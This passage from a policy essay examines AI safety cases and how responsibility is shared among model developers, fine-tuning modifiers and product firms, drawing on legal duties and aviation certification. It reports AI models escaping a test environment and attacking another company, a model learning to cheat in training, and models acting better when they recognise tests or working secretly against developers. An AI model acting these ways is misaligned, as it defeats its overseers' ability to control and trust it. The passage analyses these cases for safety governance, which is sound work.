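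A developer that publishes its weights gives up most of this control. Buhl and colleagues want developers to keep checking a safety case after release. If a developer estimates in its safety case that a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, for instance, it should track how many the model actually refuses. It can't do this for copies running on other people's computers. If someone finds a new way around the refusals, the developer can publish a warning and a better version, but it can't make anyone switch.

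Still, the developer had full control when it decided to publish, so it can fairly be asked to justify that decision. Its safety case needs a wider margin than one for a system behind an API, because the case has to hold without monitoring or later repairs.

### Risks that come before any product

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* reports that two employees had raised concerns months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. OpenAI told the newspaper that it takes such concerns seriously. No customer's safety case could have covered this danger,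 because it came from OpenAI's testing.

Developers also use their own models, often before selling them, to write code for training systems or to monitor other models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers several kinds of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. For some of these, the report argues that a catastrophe is more likely to come from use inside Anthropic than from customers' use.

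This premise supports asking for a safety case from anyone who trains a model, not only the original developer. Cursor's Composer 2.5, for example, learned to cheat during Cursor's own training.

### One safety case for many products

Suppose 5,000 firms build products on one developer's model, and a full safety case costs $5 million, the price of the ten specialists in the start-up example. If every firm wrote its own, they would spend $25 billion in total, mostly on retesting the same model with less access than the developer has. If the developer wrote one safety case and each firm added a $50,000 supplement about its own product, the total would be $255 million.

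The saving depends on the products leaving the system's abilities roughly as they were when the developer assessed them. But tools added later can change those abilities a lot. Kimi K2.5, for example, scored almost eight percentage points higher with one company's surrounding software than with another's, although the weights were identical.

A developer can allow for this by testing with the best tools it has and leaving a margin for better ones. Suppose its red line is success on 25% of a set of hacking tasks. The system succeeds on 10%, and the developer forecasts that a year of better tools will raise that to 18%. The safety case can then cover most products, because few firms will build better tools than the developer expected. A firm that specialises in automated hacking might, so the developer should require such customers to run the test themselves and report the score.

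A mistake in a shared safety case also affects every product that relies on it. If the developer has overlooked a way round its filters, all 5,000 products have the same fault and all 5,000 supplements rely on a false claim. The developer therefore needs a quick way to tell its customers when part of the argument fails. Buhl and colleagues also expect broad safety cases to become harder to defend as systems become more capable. Developers may have to argue for particular applications instead of general release, which would reduce the saving.

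### An author who wants a particular answer

A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a system wants to release it, so its safety case may present only the arguments for release. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases used merely to approve decisions already made. They also report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks writing safety cases makes people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

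Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 concluded that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, did not think that the report adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic had given METR unpublished material for its assessment, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

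The August report covered the same subject. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both times the outside reviewers were harder to satisfy than the author, as expected if self-interest affects the writing. But the August report also disclosed the filters that had been off and downgraded one of Anthropic's own February verdicts, so an author with a stake in the outcome does not always hide bad news.

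One remedy would be to have an outsider write the safety case, but that would be slow. Apollo Research is one of four organisations that OpenAI invited to assess it in November 2026. It is sending six people for four months to examine four claims, all about whether models might secretly work against their developer. A full safety case has many more claims. The developer could also more easily disown a conclusion that somebody else had written.

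It makes more sense for the developer to write the safety case and for outsiders to challenge it, provided they can see what the developer saw. Under an arrangement Reuters described in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

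OpenAI's arrangement is more restrictive. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". According to an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

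The limits on talking to staff are a weakness. The two employees who warned OpenAI's executives knew something that a reviewer reading only the official safety documents might have missed.

Both companies also choose their own reviewers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of Anthropic's board, has had the power to approve the company's choice of reviewers for its risk reports. That is better than leaving the choice to the managers who want to release the model, but a regulator that assigned the reviewers would be more independent.

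### What the law asks for instead

The laws that use the status of frontier developer, or the EU's equivalent, require documents that would supply parts of a safety case, but none requires a safety case itself.

In California, a large frontier developer has to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside evaluators. But the developer doesn't have to argue that any particular system is safe enough, and the law sets no maximum level of risk.

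The transparency report that accompanies a new model comes closer to a safety case, because it concerns one model. In it, a large developer must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outsiders took part. The developer might report that experts tested whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, and that it stayed below the company's threshold. In a safety case, the developer would also have to explain why those tests would have detected this ability if the model had it, and why a model below that threshold is safe.

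A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The office has no power to reject the summary and stop the company from using a model.

Companies can also interpret their duties about internal use narrowly. OpenAI's framework for complying with Californian and European law covers its released models, but covers internal ones only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets round human oversight. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of criticisms in which Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, says Anthropic's equivalent framework has no binding provisions on internal use. The legal duties are therefore weakest for internal use, where only the developer could write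 the safety case.

New York and Illinois have adopted similar duties. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire outside auditors. An auditor can catch a company that breaks its own promises, which is valuable, but checking compliance is different from assessing whether the system is safe.

The European document, called a model report, is the closest to a safety case. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to send this report to the Commission before they put a model with systemic risk on the market. In it they must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These two requirements correspond to the argument and the scope of a safety case.

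However, each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the Commission does not have to approve the report before release. The public may see only a summary. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in July 2025, although companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the AI Act. To turn the model report into a full safety case, the Commission would have to ask for a chain of claims that a reviewer could check one by one, and a reason to believe the company's criteria are strict enough.

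### What developers write without being asked

Some developers already write more than the law requires. OpenAI (2026) said in May that its internal practices for managing severe risks go beyond its legal duties.

Anthropic publishes risk reports under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which also provides for outside review. The August report's section on misalignment is structured much like a safety case, with eight numbered claims under a core argument. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Another is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely. A separate claim is that if such misalignment does exist, Anthropic's precautions are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The report also lists its limitations, including the chance that models recognise tests and behave better during them.

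This is more candid than most corporate documents, but its words for probability can be read in very different ways. Suppose "very unlikely" meant a 1% chance that such misalignment exists, and "somewhat likely" meant a 60% chance that the precautions work. The chance that the misalignment exists and the precautions fail would be 1% × 40%, or 0.4%. Even if only one such model in a thousand attempted something catastrophic, the risk would be four in a million, 40 times the yearly limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. Other readers could choose numbers that put the risk below the limit. In a safety case, the developer should state how much risk is acceptable and show that the total risk is lower, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on how readers interpret the words.

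Unlike a safety case, the risk report also covers several models at once. Anthropic is not permanently bound to write such reports. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the employee who led the policy's latest rewrite, points out that the company has always been able to revise its commitments.

OpenAI's proposal of September 2026 concerned an earlier decision, whether to continue a training run. The company wanted safety documentation to cover technical safeguards, operating procedures and the investigation of incidents. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (Bu 卜) describes the proposed review. Someone who did not write the documentation writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument and gives a separate risk estimate, and the training team has to answer it. The document then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any one of whom can stop the run.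 Auditors must have enough access to check the claims. If anyone finds a new problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a security hole, the company must be ready to pause all training that depends on that argument.

The dissenting report resembles a "risk case", a document that argues that a system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical of risk cases because their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, and because authorities such as the British Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. That history is a reason not to rely on a risk case alone, but a weaker objection to OpenAI's version, which the reviewers read alongside the safety case.

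OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The outside assessors will examine related questions, so their reports should give some idea of how good these safety cases are. However, the leaders with a veto all work for OpenAI, and the company could change the procedure at any time.

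### How aviation divides the work

American aviation law has long divided safety work between the company that designs an aircraft and the companies that modify it. Before an airliner can enter service, its manufacturer must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the design meets the safety rules. The FAA then issues a type certificate. The certificate holder must report serious defects and supply maintenance instructions. It may also have to design a repair if the FAA finds the aircraft unsafe.

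If another company wants to make a major change, such as turning a passenger aircraft into a freighter, it needs a supplemental type certificate. It must show that the change and every part of the aircraft it affects meet the rules. It is then responsible for the modification, while the manufacturer remains responsible for the original design. A minor change needs only a simpler approval. If a change is so extensive that it requires re-examining nearly the whole design, the modifier must apply for a new type certificate. The airline is responsible for keeping its aircraft fit to fly.

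This system classifies a change by its effect on the aircraft rather than by how much work it takes, so a small alteration to the flight controls can be major, while repainting the whole aircraft usually is not. On the same principle, a company that removed a model's refusals with $50 of fine-tuning would have made a major change, although the change would count as trivial under the EU's main indicator, the share of training compute.

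Divided responsibility can fail when one company's work depends on another's. In September 1998, Swissair Flight 111 crashed off Nova Scotia after a fire above the ceiling, killing all 229 people aboard. A company other than the manufacturer had installed an entertainment network on the aircraft under a supplemental certificate. The manufacturer's emergency procedure assumed that one switch would cut power to cabin equipment, but the installers had wired the network to a different supply, so the switch did not turn it off. Canadian investigators found a damaged cable from the network near where the fire probably began, but could not establish that it had started the fire.

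The system also does not remove the conflict of interest that arises when a company makes the safety case for its own product. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. During development, Boeing had changed the software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down, letting it move the tailplane by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Key FAA officials did not know about the change.

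People who modify AI models also have a harder task than aviation engineers, who can usually work out which parts of an aircraft a change will affect. Fine-tuning a model on one subject can change its behaviour on subjects that weren't in the new training data, so modifiers can't test only the ability they meant to change.

### A developer, a modifier and a hospital software firm

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and licenses the weights to a modifier. The modifier uses another 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train the model on medical records and on long tasks in hospital software. The modifier also removes some refusals, because doctors need frank answers about poisons and overdoses. A hospital software firm then uses the modified model, through an API, in an assistant that reads patients' records and drafts prescriptions for a doctor to approve.

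Each company can support different claims, and each has to rely on others to keep certain conditions true.

| Company | Claims it can support | Assumptions it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The original system stays below the red lines for weapons and hacking, even with a year of better tools. Its training did not reward deception. The developer guards its weights well. | Nobody adds training worth more than 10% of the pre-training compute. Licensees monitor for misuse and report serious faults. |
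| Modifier | The modified system is still below those red lines. It answers questions about poisons but still refuses to help with weapons. Only vetted medical firms can use it. | The model cannot browse the internet freely. A doctor approves every prescription. |
| Hospital software firm | The assistant sees only the records it needs. Dangerous dosing errors are rare enough. Staff can carry on working if the assistant fails. | Pharmacists check prescriptions. Hospitals train their staff to question the drafts. |

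The hospital software firm can produce evidence that neither of the others could. Suppose it tests the assistant on real hospital notes and finds a dangerous dose in one draft in 2,000. If doctors and pharmacists catch 95% of these errors, one draft in 40,000 gets through with a dangerous dose, which is ten a year in a group of hospitals that writes 400,000 prescriptions a year. If the staff come to trust the assistant and catch only 80%, 40 get through. The firm can compare these figures with the errors that doctors make without the assistant, and the hospitals can monitor whether their staff are becoming less careful.

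England's National Health Service already has one standard that requires the manufacturer of health software to write a clinical safety case, and another that requires the organisation introducing the software to write its own.

The companies have to tell one another about changes. If the modifier updates the model behind its API, the firm's figure of one in 2,000 may no longer be right. The modifier should therefore announce updates in advance and keep the old version running while its customers repeat their tests. The EU's AI Act already makes most providers of general-purpose models give product firms information about what a model can and cannot do. A list of the assumptions in the developer's safety case would be a natural addition.

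In this example, the modifier has broken one of those assumptions. The developer's safety case allows for up to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP of extra training, and the modifier used twice that. The safety case still holds for the original system, but it doesn't cover the copy the hospitals use. Suppose the practice on long tasks also raised the model's success on the hacking tests from 10% to 35%. The developer's red line was 25%, so the claim that the system is incapable of serious hacking is false for this copy.

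The modifier has no clear duty to find this out. Its training took 20% as much compute as the original training, which is below the one-third at which the EU would normally treat it as a provider. In California, it has no duties as a frontier developer if only its own training counts. The hospital software firm is only a downstream developer. So nobody has to repeat the hacking tests, or show that the remaining refusals survived the new training, that the training didn't teach the model to cheat, or that the modifier guards the weights as well as the developer does. The hospital software firm could write an excellent safety case about prescriptions without addressing any of these risks.

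The gap arises because the developer's safety case expires at 10% extra training, while the modifier's duties begin at about 33%. Lawmakers could close it by requiring anyone who takes a frontier system beyond the scope of its safety case to argue that the changed system is safe, or to get the developer to extend the original case. The travel company that fine-tuned a model with 0.003% of the original compute would be well within the scope. Some developers might set a very narrow scope to push responsibility onto their customers, so a regulator would have to set a minimum amount of modification that every safety case must cover.

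A developer that licenses its weights privately could impose the same condition by contract and refuse to supply any modifier that did not accept it. But a developer is unlikely to be able to enforce such a condition when anyone can download the weights, so the law would have to impose the duty for open-weight models.
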